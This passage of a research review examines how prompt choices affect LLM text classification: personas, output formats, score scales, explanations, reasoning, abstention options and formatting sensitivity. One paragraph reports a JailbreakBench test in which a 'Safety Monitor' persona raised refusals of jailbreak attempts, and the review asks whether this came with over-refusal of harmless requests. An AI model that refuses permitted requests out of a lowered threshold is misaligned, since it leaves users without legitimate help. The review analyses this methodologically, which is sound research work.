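Other studies disagree about how much personas matter. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) gave 60 personas from different parts of the political spectrum to IDEFICS-3, an open model that reads images and text. The labels agreed closely across personas, even when the prompt emphasised the persona's politics. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) used Myers-Briggs personality types and found that judgements of hate speech varied with the type.

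The difference between Mistral-Medium and GPT-OSS-120B suggests that the choice of model could explain much of this. The instruction to think in character might also matter, because a model that first writes a paragraph as a right-wing commentator then chooses the label with that paragraph in its context.

### The wording of a persona

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, looked at the prompts in 47 papers and found three common formats for describing a person to a model. One addresses the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), one asks it to think of such a person, and one presents the person's attributes as answers in an interview. The attributes can be given as a plain description, as a category with its value, or through a name such as "Ms. Garcia" that only hints at them.

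Lutz and colleagues tried all nine combinations on five open models. In one task, the models answered opinion questions from American surveys, and the researchers compared the answers with those of the real groups. In others, the models wrote descriptions of themselves or short social media profiles. The interview format and the use of names brought the survey answers closer to people's real opinions and made the self-descriptions less stereotyped. One of the clearer stereotypes was that the models sometimes switched languages when writing as Hispanic personas. Up to 10.5% of these texts were not in English, although the prompts were, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups.

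OLMo-2-7B simulated the groups best, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times as large, so a model that is better at most other tasks isn't necessarily better at simulating groups.

Lutz and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about the hate-speech experiments, although their study did not test text classification. Telling a model directly that it is a certain kind of person is only one of the nine combinations. If labels depend on the format, as survey answers do, a study that uses a single format can't separate the effect of an identity from the effect of the words that describe it.

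When a persona combines several attributes, it is also hard to tell which one changed the model's classifications. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), one prompt for judging whether messages to chatbots are abusive describes an undergraduate aged 19 to 21 who studies gender studies and sociology and has a stated level of English. If the model labels more messages abusive with this persona, the cause could be the age, the degree subject or the level of English. Researchers would need to change one attribute at a time to find out which.

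### A lower threshold or a better judge?

A persona can change how well a model tells the categories apart (d′) or only its decision threshold. Yang and colleagues' results look more like a change of threshold. All three models rated posts as more serious than they were, with or without a persona. For example, with almost every persona, GPT-OSS-120B labelled more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech. The personas that scored best included the male, white, right-wing and atheist ones, and these also overrated seriousness less.

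If a model flags too much, anything that makes it flag less is likely to raise its score, even if d′ stays the same, as with prompt B in the hate-speech example. By this explanation, a right-wing persona would do well because it offsets the model's bias toward flagging, and it would do badly with a model that missed too much hate speech.

Rates of over-flagging can't confirm this account because they cover only one kind of error. Confirming it would also require knowing how much real hate speech each persona missed. If the personas that over-flagged least missed more of it, a change of threshold would be the likely explanation. If they missed no more than the others, they were better at telling the categories apart.

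Hu and colleagues gave models the role of a "Safety Monitor" and tested them on JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get a model to do something harmful. The longest version of the role raised the share of attacks that the model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, and the shortest version raised it by about half as much. These figures cover only attacks, so a model that refused every request would score 100%, and they don't show whether the role also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

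The rise from 53.2% to 70.9% is a shift of 0.47 standard deviations, the unit used for d′. If the model wrongly refused 5% of harmless requests before it was given the role, and the role only moved its threshold, it would now refuse about 12% of them. If it still refused only 5%, d′ would have risen by 0.47, meaning the model had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

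Gupta and Tanwisuth tested system prompts on both safe and unsafe requests and found that a prompt's priorities changed the threshold much more than they changed d′. A role that tells the model to watch for danger is much like a priority, so most of the rise probably came from the model refusing more readily. This can still be useful to a content moderator, but an explicit rule about doubtful cases would be easier to adjust than a persona.

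### Why roles might help or harm

One common idea is that a role makes a model draw on related knowledge, so that a model told it is a psychologist uses what psychologists have written. If so, roles that match the task more closely should produce better results. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this by varying how specialised, educated and relevant the expert was. More expertise sometimes helped, but the effects were often inconsistent or negligible. The domain sentence in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiment did help, which suggests that subject knowledge can be useful without an assigned identity.

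Hu and colleagues suggest that personas can lower accuracy because they put the model into a mode of following instructions, which it learned late in training, at the expense of recalling facts, which it learned earlier. In support, they point out that longer personas lowered accuracy on MMLU more than short ones, and that models trained harder to follow system prompts lost more accuracy and refused more attacks. Two models trained on the reasoning of a larger one, without any safety examples, refused no attacks with any persona, so a role apparently can't bring out behaviour that a model has lost or never learned.

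The evidence fits this explanation, but a longer persona may also do harm because it gives a small model more text to process. Replacing the persona with neutral text of the same length could separate the two explanations. The losses from names and favourite colours suggest that extra text can do harm even when it is very short and asks for no expertise.

Hu and colleagues also include classification among the abilities a persona can damage, because they think models learn it early in training. Their evidence is the multiple-choice test. Çelebi and Penczynski found no significant harm from a role alone when the codebook was in the prompt, and Anglin and colleagues found almost no average change with good prompts. Any damage that roles do to classification is small when the prompt explains the categories well.

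### What to put in the prompt instead

Some publications still recommend assigning the model a role, despite these results. Çelebi and Penczynski cite such recommendations from 2023 to 2026, including one in an article on annotation for management researchers. They also cite several papers that found personas useless or harmful, and they recommend putting the effort into the codebook instead.

For a task with reference labels, a sentence that names the setting is a better first choice than an expert role, because it can indicate what kind of texts to expect and is easy to check for accuracy. A role already in a working prompt probably does little harm with a strong model and a full codebook, so removing it is not urgent. Names, hobbies and other personal details are still worth leaving out, since they can only add noise.

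Personas need more care when there is no agreed answer. A researcher who wants stricter or more lenient labels can write that into the category definition, where readers can see it and dispute it. A "conservative" or "progressive" persona might have a similar effect, but the model's other associations with those words would also influence the labels. A researcher who wants to know how a particular group would label the texts needs members of that group to label at least a sample, to check whether the model's labels are closer to theirs with the persona than without it.

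## How do instructions about the form of the answer change the label?

A response instruction such as "Answer with the name of the category and nothing else" can change the label, even though it adds nothing to the category definitions. Each token that the model writes depends on all the text before it, so the model may give a different label after a paragraph of reasoning than it would at the start of its reply.

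The instruction also affects whether a program can find the label in the reply. Researchers call the share of usable replies "compliance". A reply the program can't read may contain the right decision, but researchers will either count it as an error or drop it from the sample.

### Sixteen prompts and three older models

In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of both effects. They varied whether the prompt defined the categories, whether it asked for a label or numerical scores, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether its wording was long or concise. They tested every combination (a full factorial design), which gave 16 prompts per task, or eight for the sentiment task, which had no definitions. Three models from 2023 produced 362,928 annotations.

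The table shows how the results changed when the prompt asked for scores instead of a label. In this scoring condition, the model had to give each label a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. "Readable" is the table's term for compliance, and both measures are percentages.

| Task | ChatGPT, readable | ChatGPT, accurate | PaLM 2, readable | PaLM 2, accurate | Falcon-7B, readable | Falcon-7B, accurate |
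|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 100 → 100 | 74 → 69 | 100 → 100 | 85 → 79 | 87 → 88 | 18 → 38 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 100 → 98 | 46 → 36 | 77 → 93 | 58 → 50 | 83 → 41 | 31 → 24 |
| Stance towards rumours | 100 → 100 | 70 → 53 | 97 → 74 | 67 → 53 | 72 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| Framing of news headlines | 100 → 88 | 67 → 53 | 19 → 22 | 64 → 61 | 83 → 19 | 38 → 38 |

Compliance varied most for Falcon-7B, the smallest model, by 64 points on news framing and 55 on rumours. It often gave every label the same score, or scores that added up to more than 1. ChatGPT almost always followed the format on the rumour task, but its accuracy still fell by 16 points, so asking for scores evidently changed its decisions.

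When asked for a sentiment label, PaLM 2 sometimes answered "negative", although the scheme required "very negative" or "somewhat negative". Asking it for scores led it to write out the full label names more often, which made its answers easier to interpret.

This experiment measured accuracy only on readable replies, which can make a prompt look much better than it is. PaLM 2 scored 76% on news framing with definitions in the prompt and 62% without them. But with definitions it refused so often that the 76% score is based on less than 1% of its replies, about 76 out of 10,408.

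### Plain labels, letters and JSON

Newer models rarely fail to produce a readable label. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, the rate of such failures within the Gemma 4 family fell from 0.22% for the smallest model to 0.01% for the largest. Average accuracy across nine open models was 72.4% with a plain label and 72.3% with the label in JSON. Replacing the label names with letters lowered it to 67.1% in plain text and 68.6% in JSON. Letters are very easy to parse, but the model has to match its chosen category to an arbitrary letter, and it apparently makes some mistakes in doing so.

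Some JSON errors break parsing without changing the label. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes models that put a formatting tag around the JSON or added a helpful remark, either of which makes the reply invalid JSON. A parser that ignores everything outside the outermost braces will usually recover the label.

JSON seems to do more harm when a model has to work out an answer inside it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models questions in mathematics, science and logic and asked for answers in JSON or one of three other formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing it with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, lowered it by another 1.6 points.

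*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three open models. Asking for JSON changed scores by between +5.7 and −3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The losses for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b are fairly close to Lee and colleagues' average, so much of the disagreement could come from Llama-3.1-8B performing badly under constraints.

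The length of the format instructions may matter too. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems was 26 points lower when the prompt included a 1,774-character JSON specification. When replies only had to be valid JSON, accuracy was 9 points lower, which was not a significant difference.

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, three recent commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) did slightly better on average when asked to use a particular format. Enforcing some formats was still risky, as GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics when it had to answer in XML, another structured format.

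For the open models, Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason in ordinary text before giving the formatted answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) supports this with tests of six small Qwen models on a letter puzzle. After the same free reasoning, JSON answers were 2.7 to 6.6 points more accurate than plain-text answers.

JSON and plain text probably did equally well in the classification tests because the model returned only a label and had no reasoning to fit into the format. Çelebi and Penczynski used JSON in every condition, so their experiment can't isolate its effect. A short JSON answer is a reasonable default for labels alone. If the reply must also include reasoning, it is safer to have the model write the reasoning before the JSON.

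### Scores in place of labels

Researchers ask for a score instead of a label so that they can choose their own decision threshold or measure how toxic a text is. The scale then becomes part of the instruction. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, tested 16 scales on five models released in 2026. The scales differed in their number of points and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. To compare them, they converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal categories.

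Changing one feature of the scale moved about 20% of texts to another category. The share was 8–10% for sentiment, 13–15% for political leaning and 29–40% for toxicity. A detailed scoring guide made almost no difference to how many texts moved. All the models sampled their answers with some randomness, so some texts would also have changed category in a second run on the same scale. But this randomness can't easily explain why the share was so much higher for toxicity.

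Negative numbers caused the most trouble for toxicity. Jo and colleagues suggest that models treated 0 as "not toxic" even on scales where the lowest negative number was supposed to mean that. Suppose a model gives a mildly rude comment 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The converted score is 0.2, which falls in the "not toxic" category. On a scale from −5 to +5, the same model might start counting from 0 and again answer 2. The conversion is now

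(2 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 0.7,

which counts as extremely toxic. The model's view of the comment may not have changed at all, and the reply is perfectly readable, but the researcher would record a different category. For anything that ranges from absent to strong, Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers, on which the lowest number means "absent".

Models also tend to score less precisely than a fine scale allows. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B gave most political advertisements a negativity score of either 1 or 8. *MegaWika 2* (2025), which rated the quality of web sources, got better results by asking directly for one of a few grades than by asking for a score from 1 to 100. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models agreed with people more closely on a scale from 0 to 5 than on scales from 0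 to 10 or 0 to 100.

If the software gives access to token probabilities, a researcher can calculate a score from them instead of asking the model for one. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), from LinkedIn, describes a system that scores answers to a yes-or-no question this way, and LinkedIn's engineers use labelled data to choose the threshold. This keeps the decision simple for the model. Both these scores and the confidence that models state in words or numbers still need checking before a score of 0.8 can be treated as an 80% chance of being right.

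### An explanation before or after the label

Asking for an explanation raised the compliance of Falcon-7B, the least compliant model Atreja and colleagues tested, from 34% to 55% on rumours and from 39% to 64% on news framing. But the request also changed which labels the models chose. ChatGPT labelled 19.7% of film reviews neutral when it wasn't asked for an explanation and 54.4% when it was, whereas human annotators had labelled 17.6% neutral. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 46% to 36%.

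In the toxicity task, the prompt that requested an explanation asked for the label on the first line and the explanation on the next. Falcon-7B called 78% of comments toxic without the request for an explanation and 92% with it. If the model kept to the requested order, it chose the label before writing any explanation, so the request alone must have affected the choice.

More recent evidence suggests that an explanation after the answer usually changes the answer less than one before it. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters questions from a housing experiment and compared their answers with and without an explanation.

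| Model | Same answer, explanation after (%) | Same answer, explanation before (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4 | 79.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6 | 64.7 |

These were choices between housing options with no right answer, so we can't tell whether the changes were improvements. Studies with reference labels find no consistent advantage to putting either the label or the justification first. In a fact-checking test in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), putting the justification first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found no significant differences between the two orders for Gemini 1.5, but found them for GPT-4 on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of giving the label first.

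Researchers who want explanations for their records should therefore usually ask for them after the label and check on a sample that asking doesn't change the labels. An explanation given after the label is weak evidence that the label is right. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), a model that was given a wrong label and asked to justify it produced a justification that fitted the label. Human raters found these justifications muddled and repetitive, so an explanation with those faults may still be a useful sign that a label needs a second look.

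### Reasoning before the label

Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether reasoning could make up for missing instructions. The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy without reasoning and the change in percentage points when it reasoned at a high setting before answering. None of these prompts contained demonstrations.

| Task | Minimal prompt (%) | Change with reasoning | Full instructions (%) | Change with reasoning |
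|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2 | +9.5 | 74.2 | −1.2 |
| Voting game | 47.4 | −11.5 | 81.3 | +1.2 |
| Coordination games | 49.6 | +19.7 | 81.0 | 0.0 |

All three changes with the minimal prompt were significant, but none with full instructions were. In the voting game, reasoning can't supply the definitions that the minimal prompt leaves out, and it may have led GPT 5.4 to apply wrong ones more consistently.

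More surprisingly, GPT 5.4 with reasoning reached 82.7% on promises with the minimal prompt but only 73.0% with the full instructions. The model's default interpretation of "promise" seems to have matched the annotators' labels better than the codebook's brief definition did. This fits the earlier finding that many of the codebook's finer rules appear only in its worked examples.

Reasoning helped the other models more. With full instructions, it raised accuracy on promises by 6.5 points for GPT 5.4-nano, 8.4 for Qwen 3.5 397B and 9.4 for Qwen 3.5 9B. The 9B model also gained 10.5 points in the voting game. Çelebi and Penczynski describe these as gains for smaller models, although one has 397 billion parameters. When the prompt contained examples, the gains on the strategy tasks disappeared but those on promises remained.

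*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on five more ordinary tasks. The table shows macro-F1 for five of the nine models tested.

| Model | News topics | Question types | Film reviews | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.84 → 0.87 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.61 |
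| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.76 | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.44 → 0.66 | 0.32 → 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.72 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.52 |

GPT-5.2 hardly changed, much like GPT 5.4 with full instructions, although longer reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on sarcasm to 0.79. The small models gained or lost a great deal, mainly on irony and sarcasm. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more with subjective tasks because it brings out implied meaning.

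Some of these changes may have another explanation: reasoning moved the four small models' decision thresholds closer together without making any of them much better at recognising sarcasm. Their accuracy ranged from 29% to 78% when they answered directly, but only from 50% to 59% with reasoning. Qwen3-8B rose from 32% to 59%, while Llama fell from 78% to 56%. Random guessing would get 50%, so Qwen3-8B's direct answers probably labelled most tweets sarcastic in a set where few were.

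*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) also found little benefit from extended reasoning. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on, were only slightly more accurate than the best other models, and the difference was rarely significant.

Reasoning also creates more ways for parsing to fail. A reply may mention several labels before the final one, or reach the length limit before giving any. Unreadable replies may have lowered the score of He and colleagues' step-by-step prompt. A separate field for the final label keeps it distinct from labels mentioned in the reasoning, and a generous length limit prevents most replies from being cut off before the label.

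### Permission to answer "unclear"

Without an "unclear" option, a model has to choose a category even when the text contains little evidence for any of them. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) points out that these forced choices hide the model's uncertainty, which then appears as answers that change with small changes to the prompt. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) recommends a "refuse classification" label for a similar reason, since written answers otherwise don't show which items the model would leave unclassified. The option can also help with parsing, because the model can refuse with a valid label instead of text that the parser can't read.

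But the option can also lead a model to avoid labelling texts that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an answer option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Across three recent models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would use the random word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four options changed little.

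Ling and colleagues call this a bias because the models got about 66% of the questions they had abstained on right once the option to abstain was removed. But guessing between two possible answers would get 50% right. A model that knew the answer to a third of these questions and guessed the rest would get about 67%, so many of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

The models also gave fewer wrong answers. Without the option, they got about 79 of every 100 questions right and 21 wrong. With it, they got about 59 right and 6 wrong, and abstained on 35. Accuracy on the questions they answered rose from 79% to about 91%. This is a bad result if nobody looks at the abstentions, but it could be a good one for a team that sends them to human annotators. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, and in the Gemma 4 family, larger models made fewer unnecessary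 abstentions.

The meaning of the extra label also matters. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), models judged whether sentences were ableist towards autistic people, and a third label covered uncertain or irrelevant sentences. The models seemed to use this third label interchangeably with "not ableist". Removing it made DeepSeek and Gemma-2 more consistent between runs, while Llama-3 and Mistral were already consistent when given three labels.

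A codebook can use "none" for text that fits no category and "unclear" for text that doesn't contain enough information to decide. In the template for promises and empty talk, "none" would have no use because empty talk already covers everything that isn't a promise. "Unclear" could still be useful for a message like "same as before" if the earlier messages are missing. Limiting "unclear" to missing information should make the model less likely to use it for every difficult case.

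## How much do wording, layout and order matter when the meaning stays the same?

A researcher can list "empty talk" before "promise" in a prompt, or set out the definitions as bullet points instead of paragraphs, without changing the information the model receives. Çelebi and Penczynski call such changes surface variations. Ideally, they would not affect the model's labels.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this subject by showing that formatting alone can change accuracy a great deal. The study varied only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing in few-shot prompts for tasks from SuperNatural-Instructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. The largest accuracy gap between formats was 76 percentage points, with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from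 2023, but typical gaps were smaller.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) lists other results from the same period. With Llama-2-70B-chat, the best prompt scored 45 points higher than the worst, which scored only 9.4%. A test of 20 models on 39 tasks found that paraphrasing the prompt could also change which model did best. These models are long out of date, and researchers disagree about how much of the sensitivity came from the models rather than from the prompts and the scoring.

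### Prompts that never state the task

Pecher and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity to minimal prompts. For each task, they compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts on five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, testing each model before and after instruction tuning. One minimal prompt for film reviews gives the review followed by "All in all, the film was". They then compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, although the natural next word might be "wonderful". The instruction prompts name the task, list the two labels and end with "Sentiment:".

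On multiple-choice questions, performance varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts and by 2–3% across the instruction prompts. The instructions raised average performance by only about 3%, so they mainly made the results more consistent.

However, the two sets of prompts also end differently. All ten instruction prompts for the multiple-choice questions end with "Answer:", which makes a letter a likely next token. Only two of the ten minimal prompts end this way. Others end with a phrase such as "Everything points to", or with the options. Some of the improvement may come from the shared ending rather than the instructions.

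The results for text classification are less clear. On AG News, a dataset of news stories in four topics, instruction prompts did worse than minimal ones with every model. LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B also did worse with instruction prompts on sentiment and emotions. In several cases, the scores also varied more between prompts. Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models handle longer instructions poorly, or that the models had seen some test data in training. Most of these cases involved models without instruction tuning. With instruction tuning, demonstrations or a correction to the label probabilities, instruction prompts nearly always did better than minimal ones, except on AG News.

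The second piece of evidence is that labels had extremely low probabilities under minimal prompts, usually ranking in the bottom half of the model's vocabulary. Across prompts, label probability correlated positively with accuracy (0.76 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.53 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.34 for LLaMA-2-13B).

Tiny label probabilities don't by themselves make a model's choice random. If "positive" has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and "negative" has 10⁻²², "positive" is still 100 times more likely. LLaMA-3.2-3B did well on film reviews despite small label probabilities. Low probabilities are a useful warning of low accuracy, but for LLaMA-2-13B they account for only about a ninth of the variation in accuracy between prompts (0.34² ≈ 0.11).

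Pecher and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the output of each layer of the model to predict the right label. For film reviews and news topics, these classifiers did almost as well with minimal prompts as with instructions, so the information needed to choose the right label was present even when the model's own answer was poor. On multiple-choice questions, the classifiers were about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts, which suggests that the prompt had affected the model's processing and not only its final answer.

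This method can overstate how much of the classification a model has done. The added classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they might identify a positive review from the layer's general representation of the text even if the model has not begun to classify the review's sentiment.

Minimal prompts can't explain all of the sensitivity to wording and layout. Pecher and colleagues rewrote whole prompts and did not test changes to single characters. They also list Sclar and colleagues among the studies that found large effects with well-specified prompts, although they took some of their own minimal prompts from that line of work.

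### Answers that the program misreads

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the variation in accuracy between prompts to how answers are scored. Measured accuracy varied a lot when a program searched for answers using rigid rules, but it was higher and varied little when a language model judged the answers. Better-designed rules gave similarly stable results, so the stability doesn't depend on a lenient judge.

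For example, one wording of the prompt might lead the model to reply "promise" and another to reply "Category: promise". If the scoring rule accepts only replies that begin with a category name, the second wording will score much worse even though the model chose the same categories.

Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation. On newer benchmarks, model rankings correlated at 0.81 across 12 prompt templates, which is high but still allows some changes in rank. Misread answers are also unlikely to explain the variation when the model answers in JSON, as in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments.

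### Layout and paraphrase with a full codebook

Çelebi and Penczynski presented the same text in five layouts. Their usual layout used headers and bullet points in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The others were titles with bullet points, titles with paragraphs, bullet points without headers, and plain text. Comparing each of the other four with the Markdown layout on three tasks gives 12 comparisons per model and level of detail. The table shows how many were significant at p < 0.001.

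| Model | Minimal prompt: better | Minimal prompt: worse | Full codebook: better | Full codebook: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Layout made a significant difference in 12 of 48 comparisons with the minimal prompt but in only 2 of 48 with the full codebook. The changes went in both directions, so there is no layout to recommend. Four of GPT 5.4's 24 comparisons were significant, so the paper's introduction slightly overstates the result in saying that surface variations had no significant effect on that model.

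Çelebi and Penczynski point out that their "minimal" prompt is about as detailed as the instruction prompts in Pecher and colleagues' experiment. It named the task and the labels, but the results were still not fully stable, and they were least stable for Qwen 3.5 9B. The definitions and rules in the codebook seem to have provided the remaining stability.

Çelebi and Penczynski paraphrased the prompts by having them translated into Turkish or German and back into English. Without demonstrations, this changed accuracy by less than one point for every model. With demonstrations, the smaller models' accuracy sometimes changed, but in no consistent direction. Padding the codebook had likewise affected the small models but not GPT 5.4.

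They suggest using stability to test a prompt. If a new layout or paraphrase changes the results, the prompt probably lacks information. But stable results don't show that the prompt has enough information, because a model that labelled every message in the voting game "level 1" would be perfectly stable and right only about half the time.

### The order of the entries

These results measure accuracy, which can stay the same even when many labels change. In a study of political event classification, He and colleagues reversed the order of the 15 codebook entries without changing the wording of the definitions. With the richest codebook, this changed 21.2% of the labels, averaged over four models, but accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.619 to 0.625. With the short definitions, 25.5% of the labels changed.

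They also shuffled the entries and measured agreement across the three orders with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all labels match and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.78 with the richest codebook, 0.74 with the short one, and 0.67 with demonstrations and no definitions, where only the list of allowed labels changed order. As with layout, labels were more stable when the prompt had more detail, but plenty of disagreement remained.

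This is consistent with the results for GPT 5.4, because He and colleagues used much smaller models and Çelebi and Penczynski didn't test category order. It also shows that a stable accuracy score is weak evidence of stable labels. Anyone who plans to use the individual labels as data should reverse the order of the codebook once on a sample and count how many labels change.

### Noise between runs, and how to allow for it

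Some labels change between runs even at temperature zero because the model's probabilities can differ slightly. Computers round numbers during long calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two labels are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model chooses.

Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies that ran the same prompt 30 to 50 times and found that 8–12% of classifications changed across runs. If those figures count every item that changed at least once, any two runs would differ on fewer items. The 21.2% change from reversing the codebook therefore looks too large to be noise alone, although He and colleagues give no figure for two runs in the same order. Repeating a run in the same order is an easy way to estimate how many changes to expect from noise.

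The reversed codebook also illustrates how McNemar's test works. He and colleagues don't report how many labels went from right to wrong, so the split in this table is hypothetical, chosen to fit their averages for 312 texts.

| | Right in reversed order | Wrong in reversed order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in original order | 171 | 22 | 193 |
| Wrong in original order | 24 | 95 | 119 |
| Total | 195 | 117 | 312 |

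The test statistic is

(24 − 22)² / (24 + 22) = 0.09,

far below the 10.8 needed for p < 0.001, or even the 3.8 needed for p < 0.05. Had 40 labels become right and only 6 become wrong, it would have been 25.1, and accuracy would have risen by 11 points.

The test compares how many items go from right to wrong with how many go from wrong to right. Two runs of the same prompt are interchangeable, so these numbers should be equal on average. A clear imbalance between two different prompts suggests that the change in prompt made a difference.

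Testing both versions on the same items also makes the comparison more sensitive. If the two accuracy scores came from separate samples of 312 texts, the standard error of their difference would be about 3.9 points. With the pairs in the table, it is about 2.2 points (√46 / 312), because items that both versions get right or both get wrong don't add to the uncertainty.

But McNemar's test can't detect changes that cancel out. In this example, switching codebooks changed the labels of 66 texts, or one in five. Of those labels, 22 became wrong, 24 became right, and 20 went from one wrong category to another, so the test finds no significant difference between the codebooks.

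### A single character between demonstrations

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy can depend heavily on the character that separates one demonstration from the next. The study tried 30 separators, such as a line break, a comma and a question mark, and changed nothing else in the prompt. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst separator, in percentage points, on three multiple-choice tests.

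| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The gaps are large, but few people would use most of these separators. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored 69.7% with a line break and between 59.2% and 61.8% with each of the other 29 characters, so most of the gap is between the line break, which is the usual choice, and everything else. But on MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B did better with an exclamation mark (65.0%) than with a line break (52.5%).

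The scoring method may also matter. Gemma-2-9B scored at most 60.2% on MMLU here, but it reached 72.1% when Cappelletti and colleagues started its reply with a fixed phrase before reading the label probabilities. The separator might therefore affect how likely the model is to begin its reply with a letter, as well as which answer it gives the highest probability.

GPT-4o had an even larger gap on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an at sign. Excluding the question mark and the colon reduces the gap to 17.6 points. Su and colleagues had to extract GPT-4o's answers from its written replies, and they replaced their first extraction rule because it misread those replies. If the new rule still missed some answers after certain separators, part of the remaining gap would be scoring error.

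The paper recommends naming the separator in the prompt, which raised average accuracy for all three models on all three tests. It describes this as an improvement in robustness, but the accuracy gap between separators didn't reliably shrink. The gap fell from 23.5 to 15.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU but grew from 29.1 to 46.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA.

One of their tests is closer to ordinary classification. The model had to sort bank customers' questions into categories, and the experimenters replaced the category names with codes such as class_00, so the model could learn the categories only from the demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations. A space hardly shows where one demonstration ends and the next begins. Each demonstration should start on a new line, with its text and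 label clearly marked.

One result in the paper also suggests that this weakness isn't inevitable. After Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B in the ordinary way on a public set of instructions, its scores with the 30 separators differed by no more than 2.2 points on any of the three tests. Varying the separators during training brought no consistent benefit. They give no results for the model before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the training removed the sensitivity or the model had little to begin with.

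### Are newer and larger models more stable?

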